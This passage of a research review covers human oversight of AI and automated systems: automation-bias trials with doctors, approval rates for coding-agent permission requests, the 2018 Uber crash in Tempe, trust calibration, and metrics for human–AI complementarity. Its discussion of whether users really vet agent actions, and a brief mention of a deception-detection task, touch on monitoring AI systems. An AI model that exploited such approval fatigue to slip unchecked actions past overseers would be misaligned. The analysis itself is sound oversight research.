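*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 experiments on automation bias published since 2015, with 19,774 participants. It found that people's knowledge of AI, their professional experience and the effort of verifying an answer all affect how much they over-rely on AI. Explanations were often not enough to correct the bias, but people who put more effort into verification were less likely to accept wrong recommendations. An earlier review it cites found automation bias even in people with a single task, especially if checking was mentally demanding. This is a useful correction to the 1993 result, because checking a diagnosis or a page of code can take as much thought as producing it, while checking a gauge takes one glance.

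The clearest tests give professionals advice that the researchers know to be wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. One group saw only correct advice, while the other saw advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. Diagnostic accuracy was 85 per cent in the group that saw only correct advice and 73 per cent in the other. If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, the doctors' scores on those cases were about 23 points lower.

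The trial is a preprint with few participants, and it had no group working without AI, so it shows that doctors did worse with wrong advice than with right advice, but not how they would have done alone. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour and colleagues, 2023) included that comparison. In this study, 457 American clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute breathing failure, and their diagnoses were right 73 per cent of the time without AI. A standard image-reading model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and a deliberately biased one lowered it by 11.3. On these figures, a hospital that did not know which of the two models it had would need to be about 80 per cent sure that it was the standard one before the expected benefit outweighed the expected harm.

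Experience only partly protected radiologists against wrong suggestions in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when it was wrong |
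|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 45% |

When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists resisted it about twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still gave the wrong answer more than half the time. Reading the table as a comparison with unaided work would overstate the harm, because correct suggestions probably raised the figures in the middle column. Wrong advice was also far more common than a hospital would tolerate, which could have made the radiologists more suspicious than usual or made the test harder than their normal work. All three studies used cases prepared for research, so no patient would suffer from a hasty answer.

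### How programmers supervise coding agents

Coding agents provide large-scale evidence from real work. *Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 93 per cent of the agent's requests for permission. Anthropic interprets this as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people stop reading what they approve.

The figure is consistent with fatigue but doesn't prove it. If 93 per cent or more of the requests are harmless, a careful user would also approve about that many. Approval records don't show how many of the approved requests were harmful. To find out, somebody would have to examine a sample of them, or insert a few test requests that users ought to reject but that would do no harm if approved. Bainbridge warned that artificially increasing a computer's failures would destroy the operator's trust in it, so the tests would have to be rare or users would have to know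 about them.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), another Anthropic publication, reports that new users of Claude Code let the agent run without asking for permission in about 20 per cent of sessions. Users with around 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for new users.

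Anthropic interprets this to mean that people stop approving every step and instead watch the work and step in when necessary. That would be a sensible response to a machine that is usually right, and it counts against the idea that people simply become careless as they get used to a tool. But there are other possible explanations. People who had bad experiences may have stopped using the tool before they became experienced users, and those who remain may give it harder jobs that need more correction. Users may also interrupt because they have changed their minds or want to add something, not because they have spotted an error. And watching the work and stepping in is the kind of task that people in the experiments neglected when they had something else to do.

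Usage data can show what people do when the consequences are real, which experiments rarely can. But usage data don't record which outputs were wrong, as experiments do, so a rise in how often users interrupt an agent can't show whether they are catching most of its errors or only the obvious ones.

### The crash in Tempe

Incident reports give some idea of why professionals fail to notice things. Gawron's review describes an analysis of 143 reports from NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects voluntary accounts of problems from pilots and controllers. Failure to monitor was the main error in people's awareness of a situation, and the most common reason for it was distraction by another task. Over-reliance on automation was a separate category. These findings agree with the experiments, but people can report only problems they eventually noticed.

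On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car, and her job was to watch the road and take control if the software made a mistake. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in 2019 in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

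The software had been driving for 19 minutes. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, from more than 100 metres away. The software classified her first as a vehicle and then alternately as a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside crossings. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it failed to predict that she would walk into the car's path.

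With 1.2 seconds left, the software determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before acting in such emergencies, because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently for no reason. The company relied on the operator to act in the meantime. The software sounded an alert and began to slow the car 0.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving. In Volvo's simulations, that system prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

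Vasquez was looking down for most of the final seconds and looked up about one second before the car hit Herzberg. The NTSB found that her phone had been streaming a television programme and that she had spent about a third of the drive looking down towards it. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. Vasquez later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

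The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber for having no adequate way to deal with automation complacency. A few months earlier, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. It had cameras pointing at the operators but rarely reviewed the recordings. Uber was therefore relying on a lone operator's ability to keep watching for rare mistakes, which Bainbridge had questioned 35 years earlier.

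Moray's objection does little to defend either Vasquez or Uber. Vasquez's only important task was to watch the road. Looking away could lead to a death, and watching meant only missing part of a television programme, so it was unreasonable to look away for a third of the drive. But Dekker and Hollnagel's criticism is still partly right, because the word "complacency" adds little to the measurements of where she was looking. The word also does not distinguish someone who gradually stopped watching because the car drove well from someone who would have used a phone in any car.

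Investigators could reconstruct this drive almost second by second, but they could not calculate how often operators looked away without an accident. Uber could have calculated that from its own recordings. By reviewing a random sample of drives each week, managers could have measured how attention changed with hours of experience and how it differed between cars with one operator and cars with two. They might also have discovered the problem before anyone was hurt.

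## Whether people can learn when to trust a machine

Nobody can watch a machine all the time, so people need a sense of when to pay attention to it. Lee and See argue that trust provides this sense. When a machine is too complex to understand fully, people rely on it as far as they trust it, and how well this works depends on how closely their trust matches what the machine can do.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

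Lee and See call trust calibrated when its level matches the machine's capability. People who trust it too much are likely to misuse it, and those who trust it too little are likely to underuse it. Resolution is how precisely trust reflects differences in capability. If a machine is far better at one job than another but the user trusts it almost equally with both, resolution is poor. Specificity is whether trust is tied to the right component or situation. Functional specificity means trusting some functions more than others, and temporal specificity means adjusting trust as conditions change.

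Suppose a translation program gets 98 per cent of everyday sentences right and 82 per cent of legal clauses. A user who translates 100 of each and expects 90 per cent of the results to be right trusts the program the right amount on average. But if she thinks every translation is equally likely to be right, she has no reason to check one kind before the other. If she has time to check half of the 200 results, and a check always reveals an error, she will find about ten of the 20 errors by choosing at random and 18 by checking only the legal clauses.

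Lee and See also write that trust can be based on a machine's performance (what it has done so far), its process (how it works) or its purpose (what its designers built it for). Yue, for example, judged her email agent by its performance on a small inbox, which did not reveal the flaw in its process that appeared with a large inbox.

Being a trusting person is different from trusting a machine too much. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency detected 53 per cent of the failures of a consistently reliable machine, while low scorers detected 19 per cent. Gawron describes the opposite result. Lee and See suggest, as a possibility for further research, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the machine they are using.

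### Losing confidence after an error

People often lose too much trust in a machine after they see it fail. In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) had students decide whether slides of terrain contained a camouflaged soldier, with help from an automated aid. The students considered the aid trustworthy at first, but after seeing it make errors they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. The explanation restored trust and made the students rely on the aid more even when this was not warranted, so it did not teach them to tell a good aid from a bad one.

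*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested whether people abandon an algorithm that makes fewer errors than they do. In five experiments with almost 2,400 participants, people chose whether a statistical model or a human would make the forecasts that determined their bonus. In the first experiment, they predicted how well business students had done relative to their classmates, using information from the students' applications. Before choosing, some participants saw 15 of the model's forecasts alongside the true results, some made 15 forecasts themselves and saw the results, some did both, and some did neither.

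The model was more accurate in every experiment, but people who had seen its forecasts were less likely to choose it. Of those who had seen both the model and a human perform, 83 per cent had seen the model do better. Even this group chose the model less often than people who had never seen it perform, and the difference was statistically significant in three of the four experiments that allowed the comparison. In the first experiment, participants would have earned an average of $1.78 by choosing the model and $1.38 by choosing their own forecasts.

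Participants who had expected a sophisticated model to do much better were right to lose some confidence in this one. Its forecasts of a student's percentile were off by about 23 points on average. If the students' results were evenly spread, someone who guessed 50 every time would be off by only 25. But the participants' own forecasts were worse, off by about 27 points. People who had seen both sets of forecasts were nonetheless about equally confident in the model and in themselves, and most people with equal confidence in both chose the human forecasts.

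In two of the experiments, people ranked American states by number of airline passengers. The model's forecasts were off by about four places and people's by about eight, yet seeing the model's forecasts still made people less willing to choose it, so poor accuracy doesn't explain the whole effect. Pride doesn't fully explain it either, because the effect also appeared when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts. People did seem more willing to bet on the model against a stranger than against themselves, although this compares separate experiments.

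In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) found in three further experiments that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. This need not reduce accuracy much. If people can move each forecast by at most two points, a model that is off by 23 points on average will be off by at most 25 on average after their changes. The paper also cites a survey of 240 firms, many of which did not use algorithms for forecasting. Those that did made fewer errors, though better-run firms may simply be more likely to use algorithms.

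### When people prefer the machine

Other researchers have found the reverse. According to MIT's *How we really judge AI*, a 2019 paper reported "algorithm appreciation", a preference for advice from AI over advice from humans. Jackson Lu, a professor at MIT, and his co-authors combined 163 studies to explain the conflicting results. They found that people favour AI when they think it is more capable than a human and see no need for personal treatment. If either condition is missing, they favour the human, on average by half a standard deviation. If they are right, the same person might welcome an algorithm that searches for fraudulent payments and reject an equally accurate one that recommends a treatment for depression.

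The findings also depend on what researchers ask. Lu and his co-authors found that people appreciated AI more in their attitudes than in their behaviour. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* describes another meta-analysis, which separates people who only evaluate advice from people who must decide whether to follow it. It found that people making decisions strongly preferred human advice.

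Experts can also trust machines in some respects and not in others. *Asymmetric Algorithm Aversion* reports four studies of financial technology, in which experts assessed investments. They believed that AI could use explicit knowledge effectively, but doubted that it could use tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down. Whether they accepted its advice depended on what it advised. This resembles what Lee and See call functional specificity, in which people trust some of a machine's functions more than others. Such trust is useful only if people are right about which functions deserve it.

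### Numbers and words that express confidence

An obvious way to improve resolution is to show how confident the machine is in each answer, so that the user can accept the confident answers and check the rest. But this works only if the machine is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, and the customer-service agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested mostly were not. Raees and Papangelis report that showing the AI's uncertainty had no effect on appropriate reliance. In some medical experiments, however, confidence scores have improved diagnoses.

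*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied confidence scores in a quiz tournament. Twenty-three experienced players formed nine teams, and each team drafted two AI systems as teammates for each round or game. In one part of the game, a team agreed on its own answer, then saw each system's answer, confidence score and explanation before giving a final answer. One question asked which element lies midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One system answered carbon with 93 per cent confidence after getting the arithmetic wrong, while the other correctly answered nitrogen with 87 per cent confidence.

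Each system had its own designer and confidence scale, so a higher score did not mean a better answer. Gor and colleagues report that teams who chose between answers by confidence score were right little more than half the time. But their breakdown implies that teams did this only about 11 times, so the clearer finding is that players seldom used the scores. They relied far more on their own knowledge and on whether the two systems agreed.

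A chatbot usually gives no confidence score, so users have to judge its confidence from its wording. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) warns that people mistake polished style for reliability. Language models imitate experts by using citations, structured answers and an assertive tone, and they present made-up claims as fluently as facts. They also tend to agree with users, which discourages users from checking the answers.

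Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found in *What large language models know and what people think they know* that people who read the models' usual explanations overestimated how often the answers were right. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, people got better at judging its overall accuracy (calibration, in Lee and See's terms) and at telling right answers from wrong ones (resolution). This suggests that confidence displays can work if the model's confidence is informative and the wording conveys it.

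### Explanations and the cost of checking

In two studies, explanations did not help people judge when to rely on an AI, although they also ought to let a user spot bad reasoning and reject the answer. In experiments by Bansal and colleagues (2021), people worked with an AI about as accurate as they were, and some also saw its explanations. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right. Raees and Papangelis tested two common kinds of explanation, one that shows similar examples and one that highlights the features behind a decision, and found that neither affected appropriate reliance.

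The quiz tournament may help explain why. Gor and colleagues measured 57 features of the AI systems' explanations and tested which ones predicted that the answer was right and which predicted that players would choose it. Another language model's rating of how well the explanation understood the question predicted correctness 76 per cent of the time. Players paid more attention to surface features such as quotation marks, which predicted their choice 70 per cent of the time but were a poor guide to whether the answer was right. Citing specific clues from the question was the main feature that predicted both a right answer and the players' choice. Players abandoned wrong answers 12 per cent more often when explanations cited such clues. But the study did not assign explanations at random, and the systems may have cited clues more readily on easier questions.

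Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) proposed that people decide whether to engage with an explanation by weighing the effort against the benefit. They tested this by asking people to solve mazes for which a simulated AI suggested the way out. If checking an explanation is as much work as solving the maze, a sensible person may ignore it and either accept the suggestion or solve the maze from scratch. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking much easier than solving the maze unaided. People also over-relied less when a right answer earned them more money.

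On this account, explanations often fail because they take too long to check. A paragraph on why a contract clause is valid may take longer to assess than the clause itself, while a link to the exact sentence in the relevant law takes seconds to check. The account also suggests that people will check more when they have something to lose. Raees and Papangelis contrast asking an AI whether an email to the boss sounds professional with asking it whether a tweet is positive or negative. Few people will put much effort into verifying the answer about the tweet.

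### Deciding before seeing the advice

A designer can also make it harder to skip thinking, instead of making the AI's answers easier to check. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested "cognitive forcing" designs, which made people give their own answer before seeing the AI's, wait for the AI's answer, or ask to see it. People who used these designs over-relied on the AI less than people who saw its advice and explanation immediately. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, and the designs helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than others. A company that chooses its software by customer satisfaction might therefore remove the feature that helps most.

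People who have committed to an answer may also defend it. In the quiz tournament, every team had to answer before seeing the AI systems' advice. When good advice was available, teams that were wrong but unsure kept their answer only 1.1 per cent of the time, compared with 16.9 per cent for teams that were wrong and confident. Teams did worst when one AI system agreed with their wrong answer and the other gave the right one, missing the good advice in about 20 of 31 cases. Because no team saw the advice first, the tournament cannot show whether doing so would have led to better or worse results. It does suggest that making people answer first can replace some over-reliance with under-reliance, especially among people who are sure of themselves.

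### Learning from practice

The players got better at judging which AI system to trust. Nobody told them how good each system was, and the systems had meaningless nicknames, but teams drafted them in roughly the order of their performance. When the two systems gave different answers and one was right, teams picked the right one 27 per cent of the time early in the tournament and 75 per cent by the end. The early figure is worse than chance, possibly because there were few cases, but Gor and colleagues found a statistically significant improvement over the rounds.

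The players had unusually good conditions for learning. They heard the right answer within moments, met the same systems repeatedly and knew the subject well. A programmer, by contrast, may discover a flaw in code an agent wrote only months later, after a new version has replaced the agent. Distrust can also prevent people from learning, because someone who stops using a tool after a bad error never sees whether it has improved. Teams in the game could "mute" an AI system to stop it from answering on its own, but they still saw its suggestions in the other part of the game and could change their minds about it.

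Gor and colleagues recommend showing users, as they work with a system, where it has succeeded and failed on each topic. This running record would do more than a single overall accuracy figure to help users learn which topics they can trust the system on. The record would have to start over, at least in part, with each new version of the system.

### Whether people trust too much or too little

Researchers disagree about whether people more often ignore good advice from a machine or follow bad advice. In the quiz tournament, teams that began with a wrong answer missed good advice 3.9 per cent of the time, and teams that began with a right answer abandoned it for bad advice 1.7 per cent of the time. Gor and colleagues also cite a systematic review that found under-reliance more common, and a study of judges who ignored helpful recommendations about bail. But the radiologists in Dratsch and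 colleagues' experiment often followed wrong suggestions, and Gor and colleagues cite other research in which doctors changed correct diagnoses to match an AI's.

Part of the difference comes from the task. Quiz players can usually tell when they don't know an answer, and they were unsure of their first answer in 820 of the 998 cases where they missed or could have missed good advice. They can also often recognise a right answer when they see it. A radiologist looking at an ambiguous shadow can't recognise the right answer in this way, and a suggestion may sway their judgement in either direction.

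The maze experiments suggest that stakes matter too. The players were enthusiasts competing for points, and a wrong answer hurt their team. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were novices, often crowd workers paid to do an unfamiliar task. They had less knowledge than the players to help them resist wrong advice, and less reason to try.

Whether people appear to trust an AI too little or too much can depend on whether a study counts their errors or compares error rates. Suppose a person and an AI disagree 1,000 times, and the AI is right 900 times. If the person rejects 10 per cent of the right advice and follows 50 per cent of the wrong advice, they will miss good advice 90 times (under-reliance) and follow bad advice 50 times (over-reliance). Under-reliance is more common by count, but the rate of over-reliance is five times as high. As AI systems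 improve, under-reliance will tend to make up a larger share of these errors, even if people become no more sceptical.

The tournament's figures show the same problem. The 1.7 per cent is a share of 666 cases, but in 604 of them at least one AI system supported the team's right answer. In the other 62, when neither system supported it, teams gave up the right answer 12.9 per cent of the time. The formal definition of under-reliance counts only teams that kept their wrong answer, so a team that switched to one AI system's wrong answer when the other system was right counts as neither over-relying nor under-relying. The cases used to measure over-reliance and under-reliance add up to 1,664, but Gor and colleagues elsewhere count 1,440 decisions, so the exact rates are uncertain.

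The same players seemed to make the opposite mistake when they decided whether to let an AI system answer on its own. Of their decisions to mute a system, 73 per cent came later than the best moment and 18 per cent came earlier. But Gor and colleagues calculated that moment with full knowledge of how the system would perform. A team has to see some errors before it can know that a system is bad, so some of the delay was unavoidable.

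Researchers are also more likely to notice over-reliance than under-reliance. Thirteen of the experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review measured over-reliance, and only eight measured under-reliance. Ibrahim and colleagues found a growing number of cases of over-reliance in a public database of AI incidents, but under-reliance is harder to find this way because ignoring good advice seldom produces an incident that anyone would report.

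### Measuring reliance

Eight of the 22 experiments reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often they changed their answer after seeing its advice. Neither figure shows whether people were right to do so. Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023, do show this:

relative AI reliance = switches to right advice / cases where only the AI was right at first

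relative self-reliance = right answers kept against wrong advice / cases where only the person was right at first

Suppose two people answer the same 100 questions with the same AI. In each case, the person and the AI are both right on 50 questions, only the AI is right on 30, only the person is right on 10, and both give the same wrong answer on 10. Each person then switches to the AI's answer 24 times. The first switches only when the AI is right, while the second switches 16 times when the AI is right and 8 times when it is wrong.

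| Measure | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Final agreement with the AI | 84% | 84% |
| Switches after a disagreement | 60% | 60% |
| Relative AI reliance | 80% | 53% |
| Relative self-reliance | 100% | 20% |
| Final answers that are right | 84% | 68% |

The two people get identical scores for agreement and switching, although one has excellent judgement and the other is easily misled. Their final accuracy differs, but it does not show what went wrong. The second person's low self-reliance shows that their main problem is giving up right answers, so encouraging them to accept more advice could make things worse.

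An older way of measuring reliance, which Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, uses only the advice and the final answer. It counts people as over-reliant if they were already wrong, received the same wrong answer as advice and stayed wrong, even though the advice changed nothing. Schemmer and colleagues' measures leave out that case, as well as cases in which the person and the AI both start wrong but the person ends up right. The quiz teams reached the right answer this way in 5.5 per cent of cases, sometimes by using part of an AI system's answer.

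The better measures require people to answer before they see the machine's answer, and 20 of the 22 experiments worked that way at least some of the time. But answering first itself reduces over-reliance, so these experiments may understate how much people over-rely in ordinary use, where they often see the machine's answer first. Answering first is also impractical for much of the work that people now give to agents, because people won't write a whole program themselves just to decide whether to accept the agent's version. Ibrahim and colleagues also point out that a language model's output may be partly right, or a matter of opinion, so researchers shouldn't just count whether people accept or reject all of it. For long pieces of work, researchers could instead record which parts people checked, corrected and left alone, and have experts assess each part separately.

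## Whether people and imperfect AI do better together than apart

Someone who accepts an AI system's right answers and rejects its wrong ones will do better than they would alone. People manage this only some of the time, so a person and an AI system together may do worse than the system by itself.

### Choosing the comparison

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, state the condition for complementarity as

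team's error < min(person's error, AI's error)

so the team has to beat whichever partner is better. Many studies use a weaker standard, human augmentation, which requires only that people do better with the AI than without it.

The choice of comparison can reverse a study's headline. In one experiment, people detected fake hotel reviews with 55 per cent accuracy, an AI system with 73 per cent, and people who saw the AI's advice with 69 per cent. The result could be reported as AI raising people's accuracy by 14 percentage points, or as people lowering the AI's accuracy by four. The same researchers found complementarity with photographs of birds, where people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent, and people with the AI 90 per cent.

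Ferrario and colleagues point out that even a team that passes this test may not be worth having. Two poor performers can do better together than apart and still be wrong most of the time. A better average can hide worse results for one group of patients, and a tiny gain may take a lot of extra work. A team that fails the test may still need the person, since the law may require a human decision.

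### The break-even condition for a reviewer

Human review, as explained earlier, reduces errors only if the reviewer corrects more of them than they add. If e is the AI's error rate, c the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects and f the share of its right answers that they spoil, the condition is

c·e > f·(1 − e)

The two sides are equal at the break-even error rate, e = f/(c + f). The table shows 1,000 cases with a reviewer who corrects 60 per cent of errors and spoils 2 per cent of right answers.

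| AI's error rate | Errors without review | Corrected | Spoiled | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 30 | 19 | 39 |
| 3.2% (break-even) | 32 | 19 | 19 | 32 |
| 1% | 10 | 6 | 20 | 24 |

To be useful at a 1 per cent error rate, this reviewer would have to make fewer than one right answer in 165 wrong, or correct errors that are on average more than 3.3 times as harmful as the ones they add. Both c and f will change as the machine improves. People are worse at noticing rare errors, which lowers c, but they may also overturn fewer answers as they come to trust the machine, which would lower f.

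The condition also applies to any part of the work. Suppose the AI can mark 100 of the 1,000 cases as doubtful, and these contain six of its ten errors. The error rate among them is 6 per cent, well above break-even. If the same reviewer checks only those cases, the total falls from ten errors to about eight, whereas reviewing all 1,000 would raise it to 24.

### The condition in seven clinical studies

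Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, derive general conditions for complementarity, which they call synergy. They describe each case with three digits, for the person's first judgement, the AI's answer and the final decision, where 1 means right and 0 means wrong. For example, 101 is a case in which the person was right, the AI was wrong and the person kept the right answer. A team beats both partners if and only if

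P(101) + P(001) > P(010) + P(110)

P(011) + P(001) > P(100) + P(110)

The upper line is the break-even condition written in different symbols. Its left side covers cases where the AI was wrong and the final decision was right (c·e), and its right side covers cases where the AI was right and the final decision was wrong (f·(1 − e)). The lower line makes the same comparison, with the person's first judgement in place of the AI's answer.

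Campagner and colleagues applied their conditions to seven studies in which doctors made a diagnosis, saw an AI system's answer and then made a final decision. Their published counts are enough to calculate c and f for each study.

| Task | AI's error rate | Errors corrected (c) | Right answers spoiled (f) | Break-even error rate | Team beat both partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal X-rays | 22% | 86% | 11% | 11% | Yes |
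| Colorectal endoscopy | 27% | 42% | 5% | 12% | Yes |
| Ulcerative colitis | 20% | 63% | 10% | 14% | Yes |
| Small-bowel inflammation | 19% | 39% | 10% | 20% | No |
| Knee MRI | 20% | 66% | 20% | 23% | No |
| Gastrointestinal bleeding | 17% | 49% | 16% | 25% | No |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 30% | 29% | 17% | 38% | No |

In all four failures, the AI was more accurate than the doctors. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. But the knee MRI doctors corrected two-thirds of the AI's errors, a larger share than in two of the successful studies. Doctors and AI together still did worse than the AI alone because the doctors also got a fifth of the cases wrong that the AI had got right, mostly by sticking to a wrong first judgement. Too little trust in the AI therefore explains that failure better than too much.

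A team can also succeed even if people often reject the AI's correct advice. In the colitis study, doctors who began with a wrong judgement adopted the AI's right answer in only 174 of 519 cases. Doctors and AI together still did better than either alone, because doctors who began with the right judgement usually kept it when the AI was wrong.

The AI systems in these studies were wrong in 17 to 30 per cent of cases, and five of the studies used simulated AI. If the error rate had been 5 per cent and the doctors had behaved the same way, their review would have made the results worse in all seven studies. The decision counts for the three smallest studies don't match their described designs. For example, the X-ray study has 288 decisions, but seven doctors reading 12 images each would make 84. Of the three successes, the colorectal study provides the strongest evidence, with more than 10,000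 decisions.

### What the meta-analyses found

The best-known summary of the evidence is Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024). It combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, all of which measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare results across different tasks, it expresses each one as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

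Compared with people alone, people with AI did considerably better, with an average g of +0.64. Compared with the better partner, they did worse, with an average of −0.23 and a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07. The results against the better partner varied with the task and with who was stronger:

| Experiments | Average g against the better partner |
|---|---|
| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 |
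| Creating open-ended content | +0.19 |
| Person stronger than the AI | +0.46 |
| AI stronger than the person | −0.54 |

The gain for creating content is based on only 34 results and so could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work often has a part that needs human insight and a routine part that AI does well.

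They also suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are better at judging when to trust it. Part of the pattern may come from how the comparison was made. In more than 95 per cent of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. The advice therefore only had to improve the person's own performance if the person was the stronger partner, but the person's changes had to pass the break-even test if the AI was stronger. Measuring a team against the better of two scores is also slightly unfair when the partners are about equally good, because the higher score is more likely to have benefited from luck.

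The average may hide a trend. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* mostly covers older kinds of AI, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the experiments from 2022 and 2023, taken alone, showed no overall gain or loss. That could have meant the losses were disappearing as AI improved.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a newer analysis by the same researchers, suggests otherwise. It uses AI agents they built to search for experiments with generative AI, read the papers and extract the results. The October 2026 version covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (+0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (−0.35). Without the most unusual experiments, this loss shrank to −0.20 but was still statistically significant.

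The figure of −0.35 comes from only 171 results in 54 experiments, because fewer than one result in ten included a measurement of the AI alone. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work. Still, two largely separate sets of experiments have now found that people working with AI usually do better than people alone, but often no better than the AI alone. *AutoAnalysis* also found better results where people and AI divided the work, although this is a correlation and those experiments may have differed in other ways.

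### Sending people the doubtful cases

One way to divide the work is to let the AI handle the cases it is confident about and give people the rest. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested this on 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker correctly judged whether a sentence was accurate 87.7 per cent of the time, compared with 80.6 per cent for the majority vote of several paid online participants.

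On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62 per cent or lower, people were instead more accurate than the AI, at 71.3 per cent to 60.5 per cent. Using the human verdict for those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent. The researchers picked the 62 per cent threshold because it gave one of the best results on these same sentences, so the gain may be slightly overstated, but using human verdicts at a range of other thresholds also gave better results than the AI alone.

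Jain and colleagues then gave people different kinds of help with the doubtful sentences. Showing them the AI's verdict with its reasoning or confidence made them do worse when the AI was wrong. Showing them only search results and quotations from web pages helped when the AI was right and didn't lower their accuracy when it was wrong. With this help, overall accuracy rose to 91.3 per cent. By a later round, the participants had become much better at the task, and the quotations no longer helped. The fullest display, with the AI's verdict, reasoning and confidence, now lowered their accuracy. A company that tests such a tool only once, on beginners, may therefore choose a design that later makes its staff less accurate.

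Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried the same approach on a wider range of work. They used 1,886 questions from nine existing tests of specialist knowledge, fact-checking, long documents and the detection of deception. On the questions used for the final results, GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, was right 68.9 per cent of the time, while the majority vote of human participants was right 49.9 per cent of the time. The best combination reached 69.3 per cent, but the study was far too small to distinguish that gain from chance.

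People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9 per cent of questions, so even sending exactly those questions to people would have raised accuracy to about 78 per cent. The model's confidence was a poor guide to which questions those were. On the deception tests, it was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Sorting by confidence worked for Jain and colleagues because their fact-checker's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy.

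Xu and colleagues also tested two kinds of help on questions where the model was least confident. In one, participants saw the model's two likeliest answers with short explanations. Their accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, just above the model's own 37.7 per cent. It rose by 17.4 points on questions the model got right, but by only 5.3 points on those it got wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. Participants tended to choose the first answer even when the second was correct. This is less alarming than the trials in which doctors followed deliberately wrong advice, because people did not do worse when the model was wrong, but they gained little on the questions where human help mattered most.

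In the other kind of help, the model divided each question into about nine subtasks and passed the ones it was unsure about to people. The same imbalance between questions the model got right and those it got wrong did not appear here. Xu and colleagues attribute this to participants not seeing the model's answers, but elsewhere they write that participants did see its proposed answers to the subtasks, so the reason is unclear.

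Delegation also helped only on some questions. It raised accuracy by 25 points on long documents and lowered it by 42 points on a test of graduate-level science. It made no difference to detecting deception, because the model split the wrong problem into subtasks. Given a conversation about gardening, for example, it produced subtasks about gardening and none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. All the participants were members of the public, so experts might have done much better on the specialist questions.

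### Breast screening in Sweden

Sweden's MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with AI) tested a way to divide work between radiologists and AI. In 2021 and 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. In the standard group, two radiologists read every scan. In the AI group, the system scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, scans scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scored 10 went to two. The AI also highlighted suspicious areas for the radiologists.

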